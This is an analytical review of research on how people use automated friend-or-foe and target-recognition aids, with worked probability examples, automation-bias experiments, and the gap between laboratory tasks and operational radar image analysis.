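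Software can help combine evidence from several sources. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) reports a test of AI target identification on an F-35, whose pilots generally fight aircraft they cannot see and have to tell friend from foe by sensors. The article also notes that good training data is scarce because unfriendly countries hide what their aircraft can do. Software that recognises vehicles in radar images has the same problem with foreign vehicles. When both sides use the same type of vehicle, more images of that type would not help tell friend from foe, because they would not show who is driving.

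### When no friendly signal arrives

Suppose that 70 percent of the T-72s in an area are hostile and the rest friendly, and that friendly crews report their position 90 percent of the time. Of 100 such tanks, 70 are hostile and silent, 27 are friendly and report, and three are friendly and silent. A silent tank is therefore hostile with probability 70/73, or 0.96. If reporting falls to 50 percent, 15 friendly tanks are silent and the probability falls to 70/85, or 0.82.

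Neutral vehicles make silence harder to interpret, because they have no equipment for reporting. With h, f and n as the shares of hostile, friendly and neutral vehicles, and r as the share of friendly ones that report,

P(hostile | no report) = h / [h + f(1 − r) + n]

The formula assumes that no hostile vehicle sends a false friendly report. The table applies it to three areas.

| Vehicles in the area | Friendly reporting at 90% | Friendly reporting at 50% |
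|---|---|---|
| 70% hostile, 30% friendly | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 70% hostile, 20% friendly, 10% neutral | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 20% hostile, 80% friendly | 0.71 | 0.33 |

In the last case, a silent vehicle is twice as likely to be friendly as hostile. The tracking equipment works the same way as in the first row, and in both areas an analyst sees a tank with no friendly marker beside it. With reporting at 50 percent, a display that coloured every silent vehicle red would be right 82 percent of the time in one area and 33 percent in the other.

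Even a 0.96 probability that a silent tank is hostile, or about 23 hostile tanks for every friendly one, may not justify an attack. If the only choices were to attack or let the tank go, attacking would make sense only if hitting a friend were less than 23 times as bad as letting an enemy escape. With 50 percent reporting, the limit falls below five times. A commander can usually also wait for more information, but waiting can do harm too. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* notes that operations may have to pause when troops cannot identify unknown forces with enough confidence, and that enemies mistaken for friends can manoeuvre unhindered.

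An average reporting rate also doesn't show where the failures occur. A rate of 90 percent could mean that one friendly vehicle in ten fails to report at random, or that one unit in ten has lost its radio link. In the second case, the silent friendly vehicles are close together, and an attack on the group could hit all of them. That unit's reporting rate is zero, so the analyst learns nothing from its silence beyond what was already known about the area.

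For a similar reason, a second unanswered query may add little. If failures were independent from one query to the next, two unanswered queries in the first area would raise the probability from 0.96 to 0.996. But if failures happen because the transponder is broken, it would not answer the second query either, and the probability stays at 0.96.

Different kinds of evidence can share a cause too. Suppose one valley holds 40 percent of the hostile tanks in the first area but only 4 percent of the friendly ones. An analyst who treats location and silence as independent clues would conclude that one in 234 silent tanks in the valley is friendly. If the hills block all signals from the valley, every tank there is silent, and the true figure is one in 24. Friendly crews that have strayed into unexpected territory are more likely than others to be out of contact, and they are also the crews that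 most need the identification system to work.

### Aids that cannot name an enemy

None of the experiments on identification aids described here used SAR images, so their percentages do not predict how analysts would perform. Several of the tasks are still relevant because a lack of response from the aid can mean more than one thing, and people cannot easily check the aid's advice.

Bryant summarises research by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands on the first difficulty. They simulated an infantry device in which a unit on the rifle sends a laser query and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target may be hostile, neutral or a friend whose transponder has failed. The researchers compared people's decision criterion with the best possible one, given how often enemies appeared and the consequences of each type of error.

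In the worked example, if both errors are equally bad, a person with a d′ of 1.5 should use a criterion of −2.1 for silent targets when friendly reporting is at 90 percent, and −1.0 when it is at 50 percent. Someone who used −2.1 when reporting was at 50 percent would shoot far too readily. To choose the right criterion, the person has to know or guess how often friendly equipment fails.

Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability for themselves. Those who thought the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but their beliefs about its reliability had no strong direct link to their reliance. Telling people the true reliability led to more appropriate trust and reliance. Similarly, Setter and colleagues found that radar analysts changed their criterion when told how reliable an aid was.

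A later experiment in the same programme varied the display. People were better at telling friends from enemies when a symbol faded and dimmed as the aid's reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the identification and its reliability than when it showed them separately. A map of friendly positions could similarly fade each marker as its report ages, though the experiment did not test this.

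### A delay of ten seconds

Bryant and Smith tested what happens when position reports are late. In their first experiment, 24 people guarded a checkpoint in a simulation based on a video game. Figures walked into view one at a time, and participants had to shoot enemies and spare friends. Enemies and friends differed in uniform, weapon, walk and whether they were aiming their rifle. Each person did the task without an aid, with a query device on the rifle, and with a hand-held map of friendly positions. Both devices significantly increased the share of enemies shot and reduced the share of friends shot, and neither was more effective than the other.

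However, the two aids affected the criterion differently. People leaned toward holding fire when they had no aid or the rifle device, but toward shooting when they had the map. This was reasonable because the map was perfect and every figure was either a friend or an enemy, so a figure where the map showed no friend had to be an enemy.

In the second experiment, with another 24 people, the map sometimes lagged by ten seconds. Participants shot about as many enemies as before but significantly more friends, and they leaned strongly toward shooting. They did so whether or not the researchers had told them about the delay.

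Participants who knew the map was delayed still could not tell from it where their friends were now. They could have waited for the map to catch up or relied more on uniforms and weapons, but the researchers told them that enemies were on their way to attack an orphanage and had to be stopped as quickly as possible. The researchers added this urgency because people in earlier pilot studies were too reluctant to shoot. It probably contributed to the number of friends shot, so the experiment does not show how often soldiers would make this mistake. It does suggest that a warning about late data is a poor substitute for timely data. A radar analyst with several minutes to study a still image might do better, but the analyst's map may also be several minutes late, and the image does not show uniforms.

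### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Some aids give an answer every time, and the user has to decide whether to accept it. Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, asked 91 college students to look for camouflaged soldiers in 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base. Some students had no aid, and others had one that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. Students reported only whether a soldier was present, so this was a detection task. The misuse rate was 0.27 and the disuse rate was 0.13, and misuse was more common at every level of aid accuracy.

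These rates appear to be the share of the aid's wrong answers people accepted and the share of its correct answers they rejected. If so, the higher rate did not always cause more errors, because a good aid gives few wrong answers. The table applies the average rates to 100 slides at each level of accuracy.

| Aid's accuracy | Errors from accepting a wrong answer | Errors from rejecting a right answer | Total errors | Errors from always copying the aid |
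|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 10 |
| 75% | 6.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 25 |
| 60% | 10.8 | 7.8 | 18.6 | 40 |

With the best aid, people would make more than four times as many errors by rejecting right answers as by accepting wrong ones, and they would do worse than if they had always accepted the aid's answer. With the two weaker aids, using their own judgment would improve on always accepting the answer. The calculation assumes that the average rates held for all three aids, which may not be quite true. It also counts errors that people might have made without any aid.

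Rejecting an automated system's correct identification can be as deadly as accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Advice about aircraft in nine countries

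Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these experiments, with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants identified aircraft by their wings and tails before and after advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment?* later borrowed this task. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft, and most rounds included advice. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

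People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent of the time for those with moderate levels and 16 percent for those with the highest. The researchers interpret this to mean that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know more judge it better.

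The evidence is stronger for the rise than for the fall, because few participants had much background in AI. Only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer is not the same as automation bias, since half the changes might be improvements. Participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing. Someone who has just learned this has good reason to follow an adviser with "extensive testing and training".

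When participants who had done poorly in practice and had the least AI background changed their answers to follow advice, only about half the changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. Among those with the most AI background, the figure was nearly 70 percent. Experience with AI may therefore help people tell good advice from bad, although people who know more about AI may differ in other ways.

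*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the task with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

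Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in training. Among members of the public, the description made almost no difference. Military education may explain this, but the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets were better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice compared with the public's 52 percent.

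The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is probably misleading. The paper describes the analysis as covering only advice that contradicted people's first answer, yet its 516 cadet trials are almost exactly the number expected if it included all the AI advice in the easier rounds. The analysis may therefore have counted cadets as rejecting correct advice when they were right, the AI agreed and they kept their answer.

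In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the guide to wings and tails, but an analyst looking at a tank that both armies use has no such guide.

### Random advice from a robot

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues used a task in which participants could not find the answer by looking at the image again. Each of the 135 participants saw a series of eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, and each image carried a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, either in the room or on a screen, agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile, and they never learned whether they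 had been right.

Participants' first answers were correct 72.1 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed 58.3 percent of their answers, and accuracy fell to 53.8 percent. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, these figures imply that they changed about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. They still had some sense of when they had been right, but they changed so many right answers that their final accuracy was close to that of guessing.

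The drop of 18 percentage points applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. It agreed in the other half, where participants kept 98.8 percent of their answers, so overall accuracy fell by about 9 points. In a second experiment, with virtual robots that looked more or less human, most people again changed their answer when the robot disagreed.

Participants had no evidence that the robot was more accurate than they were, which would have been a good reason to change their answers. It told them that it could process images but was fallible, and those who rated it as more intelligent changed their answers more often. This looks like the analogical route to trust, in which people judge a machine by the category it seems to belong to. An analyst with no record of whether a system's friend-or-foe labels were correct would have little else on which to base trust.

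The robot's random agreement also raised people's confidence by 16 points on a 100-point scale. In a real operation, a friend-or-foe label that merely repeated the analyst's assumption could have the same effect. For instance, the software might label a tank hostile because most tanks in the area are hostile, when the analyst already thought so for the same reason.

### Judging intent from movement

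Movement can reveal more when people can watch how a vehicle responds to them. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) analysed results from 126 people who steered a ship on a simplified radar-like display with six other ships. One of the six either hunted the participant's ship or shadowed it by copying its moves, while the others followed their own courses. About a quarter of all moves were random, so participants had to watch for a consistent pattern. In earlier studies without an aid, people had correctly identified both the ship and its behaviour about half the time, compared with the 8 percent expected from guessing.

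In this experiment, an aid highlighted the ship that seemed most likely to be hostile. It made participants faster and more accurate, though they still fell short of the best possible performance. They often followed its suggestion. Half the participants also read why the aid had chosen that ship, but the explanation had little effect.

A person who followed the aid when it was wrong may still have been checking its advice. The aid chose the ship whose recent moves best fitted a hostile pattern. When it was wrong, an innocent ship had usually moved suspiciously by chance, and a person watching those moves could easily have reached the same conclusion. The aid's explanation described the same moves, so it gave people no separate evidence of the error.

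A single radar image shows no behaviour, and the analyst cannot approach a parked tank to see how it reacts. A series of images might show a tank following a friendly convoy, but it could just as easily be a friendly tank trying to rejoin its unit as an enemy in pursuit. The analyst and the software would both be interpreting the same track. Asking the convoy's commander whether a tank was missing would provide evidence that neither of them had.

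## What laboratory tasks reproduce and what they leave out

Shooting figures at a simulated checkpoint is different from reading a radar image, and even experiments with real radar images simplify the work. Applying their results to operations assumes that the images are as hard to read as those analysts see at work, that the aid makes the same kinds of error as the one analysts use, that participants have the same reasons as analysts to avoid each error, and that the two groups are comparable in training and alertness.

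Two experiments with trained analysts help test these assumptions. In 2008, Setter and colleagues had Israeli analysts look for military vehicles using a simulated recogniser. In *Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues tracked the gaze of analysts, radar engineers and novices as they searched radar images for signs of change. The table compares these tasks with See and colleagues' launcher search, Spain's one-second images and the working conditions planned for SAIP.

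| Task | Images | Viewing time | Targets | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher search (1997) | Real, about 0.6 km across | About 5 seconds for a correct answer | One in every image | Air base volunteers |
| Vehicle search with a simulated recogniser (2008) | Real vehicles pasted into real backgrounds | About a minute | Several in every image | Trained analysts |
| One-second images (2009) | Simulated objects under random noise | One second | In half the images with a message | Students |
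| Change search with eye tracking | Real, each paired with an image of changes | Up to 45 seconds | In half the pairs | Analysts, engineers and novices |
| SAIP | Real, 10 square kilometres each | About two minutes | Unknown beforehand | Trained analysts |

### Clutter, context and time

Ewing, Redding and Kettler (2007), in *Human target detection performance using synthetic-aperture radar imagery in a quasi-operational context*, tried to match surveillance work as closely as a controlled test allows. They had image analysts search SAR images and plotted the results as a receiver operating characteristic, a curve that shows how the hit rate rises as a person accepts more false alarms. Target-to-background contrast and the amount of clutter accounted for most of the variation in analysts' detection rates.

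An experiment with realistic clutter and contrast therefore probably reproduces much of what makes a vehicle hard to find. Spain's random noise did not, because it contained no trees or buildings that could be mistaken for a vehicle. But the finding does not show that fatigue and expectation are unimportant if all the analysts worked for about the same length of time and expected about the same number of targets, because a factor that stays constant cannot explain differences in the results.

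Analysts at work also use more than one image of a place. For *Ethnographic Methods for Experimental Design*, McNamara, Cole and colleagues observed SAR analysis for about 18 months and interacted with more than fifty people who worked in it. They recorded the screens of about twelve analysts as each reviewed several dozen images, then went through each recording with the analyst. The analysts relied mostly on two types of radar image, although training and written procedures prescribed others as well. The researchers used this finding to choose the images for their eye-tracking work; following the prescribed procedures would have meant testing a task that analysts do not perform.

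Cole, Stevens-Adams and colleagues (2014), in *Applying Cognitive Work Analysis to a Synthetic Aperture Radar System*, observed and interviewed two analysts for about 50 hours. The analysts reviewed events after colleagues in the field had made a rapid first assessment, and they used records of weather, farming and animal movements to interpret what the radar showed. Sometimes images were missing or the equipment was slow, and repairs could take days or weeks. Laboratory participants work without these records or interruptions.

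In the 2008 experiment, Setter and colleagues provided some context by arranging the military vehicles according to combat doctrine and placing the trucks and bulldozers more freely. The analysts still asked for more, including an earlier image of the same area, an optical photograph and the dimensions of each vehicle. If they have this information at work, they might do better there than in the experiment, at least when it is up to date.

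The amount of ground to search is harder to reproduce. The 2008 images had about 179,000 pixels, and analysts took about a minute over each. With SAIP, an analyst had two minutes to search a scene of ten million pixels, or about 27 times as many pixels per minute. Much of a large scene is empty ground that needs only a glance. But even in the small images, with no time limit, eye tracking showed that nine analysts never looked at about 6 percent of the vehicles. They also returned to some vehicles they had already examined and not marked, perhaps because they had lost track.

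### An aid with fixed error rates

The recogniser in the 2008 experiment marked 80 percent of the targets with red ellipses, and 80 percent of its marks were on targets. Setter and colleagues tested 25 analysts but excluded five whose knowledge of radar targets proved superficial. The other 20 reported 79 percent of the targets and about 27 percent of the distractors, which were trucks and bulldozers. Among the objects the recogniser had marked, they reported 84 percent of the targets and about 40 percent of the distractors.

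The corresponding rates for unmarked objects follow from these figures if targets and distractors were about equally common.

| | Targets reported | Distractors reported | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 84% | 40% | −0.37 | 1.25 |
| Unmarked | 59% | 23% | +0.25 | 0.96 |

The analysts' criterion for reporting a target was about 0.6 lower for marked objects than for unmarked ones. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best gap for someone with a d′ of 1.1 would be about 2.5. If the analysts had copied the aid, they would have reported 80 percent of the targets and 20 percent of the distractors, slightly better than they did. There was no unaided block for comparison, so it is not possible to tell how much of the gap was compliance and how much was reliance.

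The researchers note that the analysts rejected 60 percent of the false marks, so they did not simply follow the marks. With a real recogniser, that figure may be lower. A researcher who simulates an aid chooses which objects it marks wrongly, whereas real software is most likely to mark the objects that look most like targets. An analyst would find those false marks the hardest to reject.

The eye-tracking part of the study also provides some evidence against attentional tunnelling, though only weak evidence, because each of the nine analysts saw just eight test images and the researchers had told them to examine every vehicle. Analysts looked at marked targets for an average of 3.6 seconds and unmarked ones for 2.7, and at marked distractors for 3.3 seconds and unmarked ones for 2.2. But they were no more likely to skip an unmarked vehicle than a marked one.

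### When targets are rare

Most of the ground a military radar covers contains no launcher, but every task in the table except SAIP had a target in at least half the images. Medical researchers face a similar mismatch. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, whereas laboratory searches usually have a target in 50 or 100 percent of trials.

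People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe experiments in which miss rates rose from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent when targets became rarer and nothing else changed. They then combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between conditions in which 1 to 30 percent of trials had a target and conditions in which 40 to 60 percent did. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large difference, but their sensitivity did not change reliably.

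A stricter criterion can be the right choice. Suppose an analyst with a d′ of 2 examines 1,000 images, 20 of which contain a launcher. With a criterion of 0, the analyst finds 17 launchers and makes about 155 false reports. The criterion that produces the fewest errors is ln(49)/2, or about 1.9. With that criterion, the analyst finds only three launchers but makes two false reports. The high miss rate is a fault only if missing a launcher is much worse than making a false report, as it usually is in a search for missile launchers.

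Training does not seem to remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. However, none of the image categories they compared was radar.

The cause is more disputed. One leading account is that people both demand more evidence before they call something a target and give up searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead blame drifting attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of trials. The cause affects what an aid could do, because a mark might bring a wandering mind back to the image but would not by itself persuade an attentive analyst who demands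 strong evidence.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons. The shift was larger, by about one standard deviation, when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In experiments on finding cancerous blood cells and spotting road hazards, people became less willing to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they got this feedback. When people classify items one at a time without feedback, the effect can reverse, and they call more things targets as real targets become rarer.

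Analysts seldom learn immediately whether a report was right. Cole and colleagues observed two analysts who later compiled a list of events they called "ground truth" from imagery and other agencies' reports. A target that everyone had missed would not appear on that list. Experiments that give feedback on every trial, such as Spain's, may therefore exaggerate how strict analysts become when targets are rare. Experiments in which half the images contain a target leave out this effect.

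The rarity of targets also affects how analysts check marks. In the radar experiments, at least one mark in six was correct, compared with about 7 in 100 in the earlier example of a single launcher in 100 square kilometres. An analyst who has rejected a dozen false marks in a row may become too strict and reject the next one even if it is the launcher. No experiment with radar images has tested this.

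### Points and consequences

Laboratory scoring usually penalizes misses and false alarms equally. The 2008 analysts received one score at the end, based on how many objects they had classified correctly. They compared scores and competed for the highest, which encouraged them to try hard but not to avoid one kind of error more than the other.

In operations, missing a target and reporting a false one have different consequences. See and colleagues note that a Scud launcher can move within three to five minutes of firing, so an analyst who hesitates may lose the target. A false report does little harm if another sensor can check it in that time, but a strike based directly on it may kill noncombatants.

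*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But rarity had more influence than reward when the two had opposing effects. Telling analysts that misses are serious may therefore offset only part of the effect of seeing very few targets.

### Analysts, engineers and novices

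Matzen and colleagues compared eight professional SAR analysts with eight people who regularly used radar images in other work, mostly as engineers, and eight who had never seen a radar image. Each person examined 20 pairs of images, with one image showing the scene and the other showing where the ground had changed between two radar passes. Participants worked without an aid and received no feedback until the end.

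| | Analysts | Engineers and similar | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74.4% | 70.0% | 56.9% |
| Average time | 9.5 s | 14.5 s | 22.4 s |
| Time until first look at the target area | 2.1 s | 3.0 s | 5.3 s |
| Share of gaze in the target area | 57% | 42% | 27% |

Novices did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The analysts were not significantly more accurate than the engineers, but they were significantly faster. With only eight people in each group and 20 image pairs, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

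The researchers also used software to calculate how conspicuous each part of an image was from its intensity, orientation and colour. Novices looked more at the target area when it was more conspicuous, and its conspicuousness accounted for 71 percent of the variation in their gaze from image to image. The figure was 2 percent for analysts, who had learned where to look whether or not anything there stood out.

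A coloured box stands out on a grey radar image, and students may look at it for that reason alone, so experiments with students could exaggerate how much marks draw attention. Analysts also have reason to look because the mark may be right, and the Israeli analysts did look longer at marked vehicles. Since the two groups may look for different reasons, they might also need different remedies. Making the boxes fainter would help only people who look at them because they are bright.

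Not all professional analysts are skilled. Setter and colleagues excluded one in five of the people they recruited as analysts. That makes sense in a study of experts, but armed forces may employ similar people, who may rely more on the software than skilled analysts do.

### Tired drone operators

Most laboratory sessions are short. The 2008 experiment took one and a half to two hours, with breaks between blocks, whereas operational crews may work through the night. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 US Army drone operators in the evening, mostly after duty days of more than 12 hours. The researchers also tried to recruit operators for sessions on their one free day a week, but nobody volunteered.

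Each operator flew a 60-minute mission in an Army simulator. The main task was to look for an important person in a busy civilian area. A new aid also reported the positions of enemy armoured vehicles, and the operator had to confirm or deny each report. The aid was 90 percent accurate for half the operators and 70 percent for the rest. The researchers wanted a reliable way to create high and low trust for a later study of fatigue.

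Neither of two trust questionnaires showed a significant difference between the groups, whose aids differed in accuracy. Earlier research had led Wilson and colleagues to expect a difference of one standard deviation, but they found less than 0.2. The pandemic kept them from recruiting the 34 people they needed. With 22, the margin of error is roughly 0.85 standard deviations in either direction, so the accuracy of the aid may still have had a moderate effect on trust.

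Answers to two questionnaire items suggest that operators noticed something about the aid's accuracy. Those with the better aid agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain, but the complete questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. The operators may have had too little evidence to judge the aid. If a mission contained ten reports, the two aids would have differed by only two errors, and the operators also had another task. In a typical laboratory task, people see an aid succeed and fail dozens of times with nothing else to do.

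Fatigue seemed to matter more. In a further analysis, trust in the 90 percent aid exceeded trust in the 70 percent aid by 5.0 points among very tired operators, 1.4 among moderately tired operators and 0.4 among those who were hardly tired. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired people become more sensitive to an aid's failures because checking it takes effort. But the analysis split 22 people into six groups, averaging fewer than four each, and fatigue was rated after the mission, so working with a poor aid could itself have tired people.

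The researchers recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggestions, which would be the most useful result for studying compliance, but they published only questionnaire results.

### Aboard the JSTARS aircraft

The evaluation by Riegler and colleagues comes closer to operational conditions than any other published research on radar aids. It covered demonstration flights in 1997 of JSTARS, a US Air Force aircraft whose crew used radar to watch the ground and passed targets to fighters. Operators could view sharper radar images than usual, with recognition software that put boxes around possible missile launchers and reported whether each launcher's missile was raised, lowered or absent. Four operators completed questionnaires, and a human factors engineer observed one 11-hour flight.

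The operators gave the boxes an average rating of 4.75 for helping them understand the situation, on a scale where 3 meant no effect and 5 a strongly positive one. Riegler and colleagues conclude that the software improved understanding without adding to workload. However, only three operators answered the workload question, and one of them said every type of information somewhat increased their workload. Two of the four operators also based some of their answers on a laboratory demonstration instead of a flight.

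The evaluation did not measure hits or false alarms, and favourable ratings are a poor substitute for those measures. In the 2008 experiment, 19 of 25 analysts preferred a magnifier that moved over the image to one in a side window, but the choice of magnifier made no difference to accuracy.

The operators' complaints are more informative because they concern things that laboratory tasks leave out. The radar image and the aircraft's normal map did not fit on the display together, and one operator said this caused a loss of awareness. The same operator warned that unless the software became part of the normal display, using it would become "one person's only task", as it is for participants in most experiments. Three of the four operators also wanted a simple confidence figure beside each mark. Such figures strongly affected what people reported in Spain's experiment.

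### Colleagues and superiors

Participants in the radar experiments worked alone, and their answers were final. In the 2008 study, they could not remove a mark they had made by mistake. SAIP's analysts could change or delete entries and had a supervisor. Cole and colleagues observed analysts who compared events with their coworkers.

A second person does not automatically catch what the first one missed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including having two people search together. Only inserting short periods with frequent targets and feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. A reviewer who examines the scene later with different information might do better than a partner looking at the same screen.

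There is even less evidence about the effects of authority. Participants in these experiments did not have to persuade a superior, and no weapon depended on their answers. The results therefore do not show whether a junior analyst who doubts a mark would say so or would let it pass because agreeing is easier.

### Why simple tasks are still needed

The main argument for a laboratory task is that the researcher knows the right answer, which often never emerges in operations. See and colleagues note that there was no evidence that a single Iraqi mobile Scud launcher was destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War, so analysts of that war's imagery would have had little to check their reports against. Even the "ground truth" that Cole and colleagues describe consisted of analysts' own assessments, so a mistake made by both the software and the analysts would be scored as a success.

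Simple tasks also let researchers choose the aid's errors. The real detector that See and colleagues used tended to put false boxes on images that were probably difficult anyway, so it was hard to tell how much harm the boxes did. Setter and colleagues drew the marks themselves in 2007, so they could decide how many were wrong.

Experiments also need enough targets to measure a hit rate. If an area has one launcher in every 10,000 square kilometres and an analyst views 10 square kilometres every two minutes, the analyst will see a launcher about once every 33 hours. Estimating a hit rate of around 80 percent to within 10 points would take about 60 launchers, or 2,000 hours of work. An experiment that shows one image a minute, with a target in every second image, presents 60 targets in two hours.

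Observing analysts directly avoids artificial tasks but brings other difficulties. Cole and colleagues could not use recording software because the analysts worked in a classified environment. *Eye tracking for dynamic, user-driven workflows* (McNamara, Divis and colleagues, 2017) reports that it was hard to capture where analysts looked with eye trackers when the analysts could work in their own way. Planting vehicles in operational imagery, as Setter and colleagues did in their background images, would be a useful compromise, but the vehicles would have to be rare or analysts would come to expect them.

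### Which findings carry over

The direction of several results should carry over to service. Israeli radar analysts and American students both reported more targets when they had reason to think that a mark was right, as a sensible person would in any setting. People also tend to underuse an accurate aid. Students did so when they judged rectangles or noisy images, and the 2008 figures suggest that trained analysts did too. Clutter should make vehicles harder to find in service, as it did for volunteers and analysts. Analysts will probably be stricter when targets are rare, although a lack of feedback may weaken or cancel that effect.

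Other effects may disappear or reverse outside the laboratory. Whether an aid's marks improve accuracy depends on how well people search without them, how many marks are false and whether the software fails on the same objects as the analyst. The link between fatigue and trust is also unsettled. Trust fell among Smith and colleagues' sonar operators as they lost sleep, but the most tired drone operators appeared to trust the better of two aids more.

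The effect sizes cannot be transferred to settings where targets are rare, because the same change in behaviour has different results there. In the 2007 experiment, the 80 percent aid lowered analysts' criterion by 0.34. They found 13 more of every 100 targets, and with equal numbers of targets and distractors they would have made fewer than one extra false report for each extra target found. Suppose an analyst of the same ability has become very strict, with a criterion of 2, and works with 1,000 distractors for every launcher. The same shift would add only six launchers in every 100, with about 130 extra false reports for each extra launcher found.
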